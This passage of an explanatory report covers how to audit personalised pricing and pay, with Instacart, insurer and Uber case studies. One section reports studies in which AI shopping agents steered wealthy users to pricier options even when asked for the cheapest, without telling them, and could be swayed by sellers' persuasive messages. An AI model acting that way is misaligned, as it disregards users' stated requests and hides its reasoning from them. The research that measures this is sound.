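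ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports, for example, that customers in one ZIP code in Flushing, Queens, were quoted $8,400, even though the median household income there was $41,884, below the national figure. Of the ZIP code's residents, 70.5% were Asian. The company said that its tutors usually lived near their students, to support its claim about local costs. It called the effect on Asian customers "incidental".

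The audit shows that a location rule fell more heavily on one group, and that income doesn't account for it. Nothing in the audit suggests that the company set prices by race. Larson and colleagues counted residents, not customers, so the gap among customers would have been different if Asian families were more likely than their neighbours to buy tutoring. The ratio also doesn't measure how much higher a family's price was, since quotes of $7,200 and $8,400 both count as higher prices.

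This approach won't work for a pricing model with many inputs, like ZipRecruiter's, because nobody could enter every combination of them.

### Groceries on Instacart

In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union tested whether Instacart showed people different prices for the same groceries. They ran five tests, covering three Safeway shops and two Target shops. In four tests, volunteers on a video call selected the same shop and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. In the fifth, volunteers did the same in a conference room about a mile from the shop. The volunteers took screenshots at the end of each session and didn't buy anything.

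Of the 437 people who took part, 193 provided usable records. Most of the others had missing products, the wrong sizes or similar problems.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Products offered at more than one price | 74% |
| Average gap between the lowest and highest price of those products | 13% |
| Largest gap for one product | 23% |
| Average variation in the total for a basket | About 7% |

Baskets varied less than individual products because few shoppers got the high price for everything. At one shop, the shopper with the cheapest basket saw the highest price for peanut butter and carrots. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every product. About a quarter of shoppers had the lowest basket total, $81.24, while 5% had the highest, $86.78.

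The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found no meaningful link with any of them. The finding on past use comes only from the Target tests, because the researchers didn't ask the Safeway volunteers for their shopping history. They had only a few dozen usable records per shop, so they could also have missed modest differences between groups.

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said that only ten retailers ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

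In *Same Cart Different Price*, slides for a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) set these denials against patents that mention purchase history, age and income. Instacart said the patents used broad language to keep its options open. This reply has some merit, because a patent describes what a company might do. Gardner and Gedye also answer the claim about the standard price by saying that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. But in the study, that figure comes from one Safeway in Seattle, and the standard price isn't necessarily the lowest. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers got one of the two lowest totals, which were only 38 cents apart.

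The evidence fits Instacart's account, but it would also fit a system that sorted people using data the researchers didn't collect. A twin test could help distinguish the two. If pairs of accounts with identical histories were put in different price groups as often as pairs of strangers were, the assignment would probably be random. Instacart's assignment records would settle the question more quickly.

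Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings came out. It promised in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would now see the same prices. But retailers and brands can still test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, and Instacart had already told the researchers that brands may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. An auditor who repeated the study and recorded only item prices could therefore find that everyone was treated equally, even if some people paid less because of a personal discount. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked for Instacart's agreements with 14 retailers and brands, which may show how these offers work.

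### What $1,200 a year assumes

Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. According to Instacart's website, a household of that size spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year for the household, and 7% of that is about $1,220.

The 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets at the same shop. The estimate therefore compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest, and assumes that both do all their shopping on Instacart. The choice of comparison matters in North Canton, where 13% of shoppers saw a total of $90.47, 21% saw $87.91, and nearly all the rest saw between $84.43 and $84.92. The average was about $86.

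| Comparison at North Canton prices | Difference | Cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest total, compared with always the lowest | 7.2% | $1,250 |
| Always the highest total, compared with the average | 5.1% | $890 |
| The average total, compared with always the lowest | 2.0% | $340 |
| A new random total each time, compared with the average | None | $0 |

The right row depends on the baseline and on how long people stay in one price group. If Instacart would otherwise have charged everyone about the average, a household that got a new random price each week would lose nothing over time, while one that stayed in the top group all year would lose about $890. The study recorded each basket only once, so it can't show whether households stayed in one group or moved between them.

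Price tests could also cost shoppers money in a way that comparing shoppers with one another would not reveal. Retailers run these tests to find more profitable prices, and Instacart has advertised its pricing software as a way to raise profit on extra sales by 2–5%. If the tests led a shop to raise its price for everybody, the volunteers in a later study would all see the same higher price.

### When an AI agent does the shopping

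People are starting to ask AI agents to find and buy products, and an agent can give two people different deals even when the seller treats them identically. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on flights, health insurance and PhD programmes. For each task, an agent chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. It could also look up personal information about the user, who was one of 32 invented people, half wealthy and half in financial trouble. For example, the user might say only that they had a meeting in Chicago, and the agent would recommend five flights.

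The table shows how much more the recommended options cost, on average, when the user was wealthy.

| Agent | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when the user asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |

Eight of the 13 agents consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that this doesn't necessarily harm those users, because a rich traveller may well prefer a better seat. The differences in the last column are harder to defend, because two people who ask for the cheapest flight should get the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything other than cost.

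Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly removed the gap for most of the capable agents, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's financial information also removed most of the gap. Hiding other information, such as employment, did little and sometimes made the gap larger, since the agent could still see the financial details. Agents could also infer wealth from emails unrelated to the trip.

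These were single requests from invented people, so the results don't measure how much real customers overpay. But they show that a seller's records could pass every test for personalised pricing while the buyer's own agent was doing something similar.

Sellers may also be able to influence the agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compared how agents and people choose products. Changes in order, ratings, price or persuasive messages moved people's choices by about 4 to 10 percentage points and some agents' choices by more than 90. When two products had the same rating, the agents chose almost entirely on price.

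*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, a 10% higher price cut the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose a product by about 14%. When the researchers told the model to ignore the product's position and prioritise price, the same increase cut the odds by about 59%, though position still had a sizeable effect. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that a short instruction can change how much a buyer pays.

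If agents negotiate, there may be no listed price to record. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had one agent bargain for the buyer and another for the seller over real consumer products. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested supply-chain contracts between businesses and found that more capable models secured more of the possible gains and were better at avoiding deals that left their own side worse off. If that also holds for consumers, someone who can afford only a basic agent may get a worse price than someone with a better agent, even if the seller knows nothing about either buyer.

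An auditor of an AI agent's purchases would need the user's instructions, the personal data the agent opened, the options it saw and their order, and any messages it exchanged with the seller. The most useful comparison is between what the agent bought and the cheapest option that met the user's request. If a user asked for the cheapest flight to Chicago and the agent bought a $336 ticket when a $91 one was available, the user lost $245, regardless of what the airline charged anyone else.

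## Test whether a gap is real and large enough to matter

A complete log of offers will show some price gap between almost any two groups of customers. An auditor has to work out whether chance could explain the gap, and whether it is big enough to act on. The usual tool is a regression, which predicts each price from the customer's group and a list of legitimate factors:

p = β₀ + β_A × A + γ × Z + r.

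Here A is 1 for customers in the protected group and 0 for everyone else, Z is the list of legitimate factors, and r is the part of the price left over. The coefficient β_A estimates how much more the group pays when the legitimate factors are the same, so this tests for conditional demographic parity on average. For the car insurer with customers in Groups A and B, β_A would be $80 if expected claims were the only factor in Z. Auditors often use the logarithm of the price instead, which turns the gap into a percentage.

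### Why the usual margin of error is wrong

The $80 is an estimate based on the quotes the auditor happened to collect. Its standard error measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of quotes to another. By convention, a gap of more than about two standard errors is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that the ordinary formula for the standard error is wrong for most pricing systems. The formula treats r as random noise of equal size for every kind of customer. But a pricing algorithm normally returns the same quote every time for the same profile, so r is not random noise but the part of the firm's pricing that the auditor's simpler equation misses. That part may be larger for some groups than for others.

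Suppose an auditor collects quotes for 100 ZIP codes where most residents belong to minorities and 800 where they don't. The equation is typically off by $60 in the minority ZIP codes and by $20 elsewhere. The ordinary formula averages the errors over all 900 and gives a standard error of about $3 for the gap. The correct figure is about $6, because the estimate for the smaller group is much less certain. If the larger errors are in the other 800 ZIP codes instead, the ordinary formula gives about $6 when the correct figure is about $3, which makes the gap look less certain than it is.

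The corrected formula is

Cov(β̂) = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ) (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where xᵢ lists the group and legitimate factors for quote i, and X stacks these lists for all the quotes. In words, each squared miss stays attached to the quote it came from, whereas the ordinary formula replaces them all with their average. The square root of the entry for A is the standard error of the gap. The economist Halbert White published this formula in 1980 for noise that varies in size, and many economists already use it by default, so auditors can make this correction with standard software.

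### The Illinois car insurers

Huang and Hooker tried their method on insurance quotes from a 2017 investigation by ProPublica and Consumer Reports. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, the reporters bought quotes for each ZIP code and compared them with insurers' average liability payout per car there. Among Illinois ZIP codes with high payouts, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10% more on average where most residents were minorities. Gaps that large were less common in Texas (9 of 18 insurers) and California (8 of 21).

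The Illinois data that Huang and Hooker used cover 923 ZIP codes. In 104 of them, at least half the residents are not white. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The average premium was $482 in those 104 ZIP codes, about 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere, although payouts were only 12% higher.

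The regression controlled for average payouts and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers still charged more in minority ZIP codes, by 9% to 43%, or $34 to $158 a year at the average premium of $370. The corrected standard errors were 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, but the gaps were large enough that all 34 were statistically significant with either.

A single figure for each insurer can hide a lot of variation. ProPublica found that State Farm Mutual charged 19% more in risky minority ZIP codes across Illinois, but slightly less in those within Chicago. This is probably partly because a 1972 state law makes each insurer charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout the city. The regression gives State Farm Mutual an average gap of 25%, which may not describe any particular neighbourhood well. The regression also treats ZIP codes as independent, even though insurers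 set prices by territory and neighbouring ZIP codes often get similar quotes. Even the corrected standard errors therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

### What the insurers objected to

The best objection to the 2017 study is that the reporters compared payouts for all the drivers in a ZIP code with the premium for one imaginary driver. Lynch (2017), the chief actuary of an insurance trade group, raised it in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*.

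In Lynch's example, people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure, and those who drive 5,000 cost $100. Everyone in one ZIP code drives 10,000 miles, and everyone in a minority ZIP code drives 5,000. An insurer that would charge a 10,000-mile driver $200 in either place is pricing purely by risk. But that premium equals average payouts in the first ZIP code and is twice the average in the second, so the insurer appears to overcharge the minority area. The regression has the same weakness because it uses the same measure of risk.

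The two organisations replied that they had found similar results for more than 40 driver profiles, which differed in age, gender and the number of drivers and cars (Insurance Journal, *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism*, 2017). This doesn't answer the objection, because every profile would show the same false gap if people in minority areas drove less.

ProPublica had a better answer to Lynch's other complaint, that one insurer's losses may differ from the state average. In California, it found Nationwide's internal losses in a public filing, and using them instead of the state average widened the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied from 14% to 21%. That is only one insurer, in another state. But Lynch gave no evidence that people in minority areas drive less, and the insurers had not released the records that would show whether they do. A regulator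 could settle the question by ordering each insurer to hand over its customers' mileage, cover limits and claims.

Huang and Hooker accept that the data are too limited to judge any one insurer. The payouts date from 2012 to 2014, but the premiums date from 2017. The auditors didn't know who the customers were and inferred their race from the census make-up of each ZIP code, which can bias the estimated gap. The insurers may also have used approved risk factors that the regression leaves out.

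### Testing for a proxy

A variable may be a proxy for the protected characteristic, as occupation is for the builders and nurses, if its coefficient changes when the protected characteristic is added to the regression. As with the price gap, the auditor has to decide whether chance could explain the change.

The usual method treats the two coefficients as if they came from separate samples and adds their variances, which are the squares of their standard errors. But both coefficients come from the same quotes, so a sample that makes one too high tends to make the other too high as well. The same thing happens if you weigh yourself with and without a coat on a faulty bathroom scale. Both readings may be two kilos out, but the difference between them still gives the weight of the coat. If φ is the coefficient without the protected characteristic and φ′ is the coefficient with it, then

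Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′).

The usual formula leaves out the last term. In the Illinois data, including it cut the standard error by an average of 92%. Huang and Hooker found that the changes at all 34 insurers were significant with the corrected formula, while none were with the usual one. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, for example, the change was 1.3 standard errors with the usual formula and 15.7 with the corrected one.

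They flagged an insurer only if the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, which left 16 insurers. They chose the 10% threshold using their own judgement. With a 5% threshold, they would have flagged all 34 insurers, and with a 12% threshold, only six.

These flags don't show that any insurer used a proxy for race. The public data allowed the auditors to test only average payouts, which are their own measure of risk and not necessarily something the insurers put into their models. The 34 results also add little information beyond the price gaps. In a regression like this one, the change in the coefficient always equals the group gap multiplied by a number that measures how strongly the suspected variable predicts the group. That number was the same for every insurer because all of them quoted for the same ZIP codes, so each coefficient changed by about 9% of the gap (in logarithms). Since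 every insurer had a gap, every coefficient was bound to change. The test would be much more useful on variables an insurer actually uses, such as credit scores or occupation, because each has its own link with race.

### Make the firm show that the gap is small

Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a gap matters. A gap of 50 cents may be significant in a million records, while a gap of $100 may not be in fifty. If "not significant" counts as a pass, a firm is more likely to pass if it supplies less data.

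Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check that two versions of a medicine act alike. The regulator sets a tolerance, the largest gap it will accept, and the firm passes only if the data show that its gap is smaller. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which runs 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The firm passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is undecided. The three cases below use a tolerance of $50.

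| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Equivalence test | Ordinary significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $14 to $46 | Pass | Significant gap |
| $30 | $20 | −$3 to $63 | Undecided | No significant gap |
| $80 | $10 | $64 to $96 | Fail | Significant gap |

The ordinary test gives the wrong result in both of the first two cases. It flags a firm that has shown its gap to be under $50, and clears one whose gap could easily be $60. Under the equivalence test, a firm whose true gap is $50 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

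If the second firm's true gap is $30, it would need about six times as many quotes to have an 80% chance of passing. A tolerance can also be too tight for the data available. With a standard error of $10 and a tolerance of $15, no firm could pass, because even an estimated gap of zero would have an interval from −$16 to $16.

Some tests don't put the burden of proof on the firm. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presumes that the gap is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise, so the second firm would pass. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) offers separate tests for certifying a violation, where the priority is to avoid false accusations, and for early warning, where the priority is to avoid missing a real violation. The burden should depend on what the regulator wants to do. A regulator should have to show that the gap exceeds the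 tolerance before fining a firm, but a firm that wants to keep using a pricing model should have to show that the gap is within the tolerance.

### Who should set the tolerance

All 34 Illinois insurers fail the equivalence test that Huang and Hooker ran, but that result depends heavily on the tolerance. To pass, an insurer's gap had to be within 5% of the average premium, and the ratio between the two groups' prices had to be between 0.80 and 1.25. The table applies four tolerances to the same confidence intervals.

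| Largest price gap allowed | Pass | Undecided | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 31 |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 25% | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The last row shows the ratio test on its own. The 0.80 figure comes from American employment law, where it is a rough guide for comparing how often employers select people from different groups. It seems far too loose for insurance, since a firm could charge minority areas up to 25% more for the same risk and still pass.

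The 5% figure comes from the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 proposal for life insurers. Under the draft, an insurer would estimate customers' race from their names and addresses, then run a regression on premiums, with optional controls for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy. If the difference between a racial group's premiums and those of white customers was not statistically significant, testing would stop. If it was significant and at least 5%, the insurer would have to run the proxy test on non-traditional data such as credit scores and shopping habits.

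This procedure is too lenient at the start and too strict at the end. An insurer with few minority customers could find a 15% gap and stop testing because the gap wasn't statistically significant. In the proxy test at the end, any change in a variable's coefficient would count as unfair discrimination, however small or uncertain. Adding race to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little, so almost every variable would fail.

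Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), insurers must correct any unfair discrimination that the state's required tests detect. But according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state had not adopted any such tests by June 2026, so it excused life, car and health insurers from describing them in their annual reports.

New York's July 2024 guidance sets no statistical threshold and lets each insurer decide what is suitable for its product, according to *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024). Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) lists several measures that insurers may use, including price or approval ratios and significance tests. An insurer could therefore try them all and report the most favorable result. The guidance is stricter once an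 insurer finds a disproportionate effect. The insurer must then look for a less discriminatory method, even if it has a good reason for the effect, and must repeat the search at least once a year.

More states may soon face this choice. On 4 December, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* that Connecticut wants insurers to keep testing their systems.

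The tolerance depends on how much unexplained difference the law and the public will accept, which statistics can't determine, so the regulator should set it. The regulator should publish the tolerance, the list of legitimate factors and the method for calculating errors before anyone collects the quotes. Setting limits in both percentages and dollars would be sensible, since 5% of a $370 premium is $18.50 but 5% of a $3,000 premium is $150.

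Firms can also use a published tolerance to work out how large a gap they can keep. An insurer with 200,000 minority customers and an average gap of $40 a year could collect an extra $8 million annually and still pass a $50 test. That is a good reason to set the tolerance as low as the data allow. The tolerance should apply only to gaps that arise from neutral rules, since charging someone even $5 more because of their race is direct discrimination, and the small amount is no defence.

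## Apply the steps to pay

The same steps apply when a model sets someone's pay, with the reservation wage in place of willingness to pay. The main difference is that workers usually have fewer alternatives than shoppers. Someone who finds a shop's headphones too expensive can look elsewhere or wait for a sale, but a driver whose rent is due on Friday can't wait until next month to earn, and in many cities most passengers use one app.

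### Pay when workers have few alternatives

Suppose a delivery platform gains £21 from each hour of work before it pays the worker. Four people would do the work, and the lowest hourly wages they would accept are £8, £11, £14 and £17.

| How the platform sets pay | Pay per hour | Who works | Workers' surplus | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for everyone | £14 | Three of the four | £9 | £21 |
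| A separate rate for each person | £8, £11, £14, £17 | All four | £0 | £34 |

A worker's surplus is their pay minus their reservation wage. With separate rates, the platform takes all of this surplus, and the fourth person gets work that is only just worth doing. Competition would prevent most of this. If a rival would pay anyone £18 an hour, the platform would have to offer at least £18, even to the person who would work for £8.

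No platform knows reservation wages exactly, but it can estimate how its workers respond to pay. Economists measure this with an elasticity, e, which is the percentage of its workers that a firm loses when it cuts pay by 1%. If an hour's work is worth v to the firm, the most profitable wage is

w = v × e / (1 + e).

When v is £21, a group of workers with an e of 6 gets £18 an hour, and a group with an e of 2 gets £14. A platform that can tell which drivers also use a rival's app therefore has a reason to pay them more than equally good drivers who don't.

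Workers may not switch much even when switching looks easy. In 2020 the economist Arindrajit Dube and three colleagues estimated that e was only about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for many employers.

A platform can also learn from the jobs each worker refuses. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay*, a collection of interviews by the UK's Trades Union Congress (TUC), describes Mehmet, a London Uber driver who has about six seconds to accept each job and fears that refusing too many will cost him work. If the platform lowers its offers to people who accept readily, drivers have a reason to refuse jobs they want.

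People can also accept a deal because of a mistake. A driver who counts the fuel but forgets the wear on the car may accept a trip that loses money, which leaves the driver worse off than with no deal.

### Dubal's argument and the replies

The law professor Veena Dubal spent several years studying on-demand workers and their organising. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Dubal (2023) uses the title's term to mean paying people different hourly wages for "broadly similar work", using constantly changing formulas and detailed data such as location, behaviour, supply and demand.

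The definition includes decisions about who gets which job, because a driver's hourly pay depends on both these decisions and the rate for each trip. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, found that software at a large ride-hailing company in Asia favoured drivers who worked long hours, or several hours in a row at midday or late at night. These drivers earned 8% more per hour than the others.

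One of Dubal's main examples is Amazon's delivery vans, which independent contractors run. Cameras in the vans penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them, which could cost them a bonus. A 2022 White House document treated the camera's mistake as the harm. Dubal asks whether the harm lies instead in the way Amazon pays, since the contractors depend on these changing bonuses to cover wages and repairs, and Amazon avoids an employer's obligations. The two views use different baselines. If the baseline is the same system with a better camera, only the drivers penalised by mistake have lost, but many more may have lost if the baseline is a fixed wage.

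Dubal argues that these practices turn work into something like gambling and conflict with equal pay for equal work. She doubts that giving workers more data would be enough, and proposes a ban that workers can't waive.

Palagashvili (2023), of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, replied that drivers get different rates because riders pay different prices. She also cited evidence that higher "surge" prices lead drivers to work longer and serve more people. She saw "no real evidence" of hidden manipulation.

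Her point about surges is a good reply to Dubal's definition, which is so broad that it covers dynamic pay even when every driver in the area gets the same rate. Her explanation for different rates made sense when drivers received a fixed share of the fare, but it works less well now that Uber sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, as it has in the UK since 2023.

### Uber drivers in the UK

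Uber used to set UK fares by time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the change using Uber's records on 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that represents gig workers, and used data protection law to get the records.

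| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The first row follows an employment tribunal's definition of working time, and the second follows Uber's. Both leave out drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance.

Hourly pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition of working time but only 3% on Uber's. The figures imply that drivers spent about 60% of their working time on jobs before the change and 53% after it, so about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits. Drivers who took part in the research blamed the longer waits on a wave of new recruits. Extra drivers cost Uber very little because it doesn't pay for waiting, but they would have lengthened everyone's waits under the old pricing too.

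The median take rate, the share of the fare that Uber keeps, rose from 25% to 29%. The mean stayed at 25%, partly because on some trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger's whole fare. On others it kept over half. The University of Oxford's public summary, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), gives the 29% but not the mean. Uber took its largest shares from the most expensive trips, on which drivers earned less per minute. For each hour a driver spent on trips, Uber kept £8.47 from 2020 to early 2022 and £11.70 after the change.

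Before the study came out, an Uber spokesman responded to press reports of take rates as high as 47% by saying that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The 25% mean supports this. Uber also calculates its share differently from the researchers, by subtracting passenger discounts and outside fees. If a £20 fare has a £4 discount and the driver gets £14, Uber keeps £6 by the researchers' method but £2 after subtracting the discount.

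The study can't show how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and every UK driver moved to the new system within a few months, leaving no drivers on the old system for comparison. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that their volunteers may have had more problems with Uber than most of its 100,000 UK drivers.

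The study also cannot show whether Uber offered two drivers different pay for the same trip. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. These are averages over different trips, at different times and places, so they do not establish Sharp's claim that drivers got different pay for the same work because of "what appears to be personalised algorithmic decisions". The drivers whose pay did not fall tended to accept more of their offers, whereas we would expect them to accept fewer if Uber were paying less to people who accept readily. The difference was small, though, and accepting more jobs also reduces waiting, which can raise hourly pay.

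Binns and colleagues also tried to predict pay from more than 60 facts about each trip. A model fitted to trips from 2022 was useless for 2023, so drivers' knowledge of which jobs paid well had gone out of date. But a model fitted to 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. That leaves limited room for very large differences in pay between drivers on similar trips, but a 5% difference would hardly affect the result, because fares vary by much more than that.

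### Different offers for the same trip

In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company's focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could mean adjusting each driver's pay, or just sending airport trips to drivers who like them. The simplest way to find out is to compare the pay Uber offers different drivers for the same passenger's request.

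In 2023, two brothers sat in the same room and compared job offers from Uber. The jobs were nearly identical, but Uber offered one brother slightly more. Uber denied that it personalises fares to individual drivers, according to an NPR story published by the local radio station WFDD (2023).

More Perfect Union, which later helped run the Instacart study, did a larger test in California in 2024. Gardner's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers* describes how seven drivers put their phones on a table and compared the offers that came in.

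| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Rides offered to more than one driver | 46 | 32 |
| Rides with different offers | 29 | 31 |
| Average gap when offers differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

Palagashvili's explanation can't account for these gaps, because each ride had only one passenger and one fare. But the phones may have received their offers a few seconds apart, or the companies may have been running random tests. Gardner doesn't report whether the same drivers kept getting the low offers, which would help distinguish personalized pay from chance.

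As with the Instacart prices, the gaps would matter more if the same people kept getting the worst offers. A driver who makes 100 trips a week and always gets the lowest offer would lose about $8 a week with Uber's gaps and $149 with Lyft's.

A more recent but less direct study, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), uses the fact that Uber changed its US pay system at different times in different places. Places still on the old system serve as a comparison group, which the UK study lacked. Kala finds that algorithmic pay lowered earnings per trip and made pay more unequal, but also shortened drivers' waits between trips. The greater inequality doesn't prove that Uber personalised its offers. US drivers now see what a job pays before they accept it, so choosy drivers could end up with better-paid trips even if everyone saw the same offers.

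Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) matched passengers' receipts with drivers' in Portland, Oregon, and found that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of the fares. Each ride had only one driver, so this test couldn't compare offers either.

When Consumer Reports found passengers paying different prices, Uber replied that a trip is defined partly by its exact time and the market conditions then. If courts accepted this argument in pay cases, a driver could never find a comparator. The argument is somewhat persuasive for two passengers who each request a car, but much less so when several drivers receive the same request.

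So there is reasonable evidence that drivers sometimes get different offers for the same ride, but little evidence that the companies base those offers on each driver's predicted reservation wage. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible, so a regulator could test this by running the same trip through the pay model with each driver's history.

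### Four comparisons for one trip

Suppose a driver in London waits 20 minutes for a job and then spends 30 minutes on it. The passenger pays £18 and the driver gets £12. Another driver was offered £14 for the same trip.

| Comparison | What the driver would have received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the trip | Nothing | None |
| The other driver's offer | £14.00 | £2.00 |
| The old 75% share of the £18 fare | £13.50 | £1.50 |
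| The adult minimum wage for 50 minutes, at £12.71 an hour | £10.59 | None |

To judge the £2 gap, we need to know why the offers differed. If the other driver was ten minutes further away, the extra £2 pays for ten minutes' more driving. If the platform offered the first driver less because it predicted they would accept less, that prediction shouldn't count as a material difference, just as a shopper's predicted willingness to pay shouldn't.

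The £1.50 figure is uncertain because dynamic pricing may have changed the fare as well as the driver's share. If the old system would have charged the passenger £16, the driver's 75% would have been £12, and the driver has lost nothing compared with the old system.

Hourly pay comes to £14.40 when we include the wait. If the trip also cost the driver £3 in fuel and wear, hourly pay falls to £10.80, which is below the minimum wage. The law averages pay over a longer period, so one such trip isn't a breach, but a month of them might be. If the wait had been 10 minutes instead of 20, the same £12 would have come to £18 an hour before costs. A platform can therefore cut pay per trip and still raise hourly pay if it finds drivers their next job faster.

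The other driver's offer is the best comparator for a complaint about personal data, because the passenger, fare and route are the same. But if the platform cut everyone's pay to £12, comparing the two offers wouldn't reveal any harm. To check for harm in that case, a regulator should look at drivers' hourly pay after costs, counting waiting time.

### Equal pay law

Equal pay law in Great Britain lets a woman compare her terms with those of a man in the same employment who does equal work, and gives men the same right. Equal work means similar work, work that a job evaluation rates as equivalent, or work of equal value. If her terms are worse, the employer has to show that the reason is a material factor other than sex. If that factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also justify using it. The Equality Act covers anyone with a contract to do work personally, which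 should include Uber's UK drivers because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they are workers.

Suppose the driver who got £12 is a woman and the one offered £14 is a man. Their work is clearly equal, since the trip is the same. The platform could cite the longer pickup as a material factor. If it instead cited her record of accepting low offers, and women accepted low offers more often than men, it would have to justify using that record.

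Usually, though, the two drivers will have done different trips. Under the old system they could compare their rates per mile and per minute, but when each trip has its own price, they have no standing rate to compare. They could compare average hourly pay over several months, but a gap may have causes other than how trips are priced. In a 2021 study of more than a million US Uber drivers, Cody Cook and four other economists found that men earned about 7% more per hour than women even though the pay formula ignored sex. They attributed the gap to men having more experience on the app, driving in different places and driving faster.

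Few women drive for Uber in the UK, which makes group comparisons difficult. Only 4% of the drivers in the Oxford study, about ten people, were women.

Equal pay law doesn't help if both drivers are men, even if the platform offered one of them less because it knew he was short of money. This is why Dubal appeals to the "spirit" of equal pay laws. The US Equal Pay Act has the same limit and applies only to employees, whereas American platforms generally treat drivers as independent contractors. Making them employees would entitle them to a minimum wage and overtime pay, but Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* argues that Uber and Lyft could still personalise their pay.

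Dubal considers the practice legal in the United States as long as it doesn't break minimum wage or discrimination laws, according to Fordham Law News. The law professor Zephyr Teachout thinks it might count as an unfair trade practice, but knew of no case that had tested this.

### Laws on individual pay

Colorado came close to banning personalised pay. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026) would have stopped firms from using "surveillance data" to set an individual's wages or prices. This meant observed or inferred data about someone's personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. "Wage" included task assignments that directly affect earnings, and "worker" included independent contractors. A worker wouldn't have needed a comparator or proof of loss, because the ban depended on the data the firm used.

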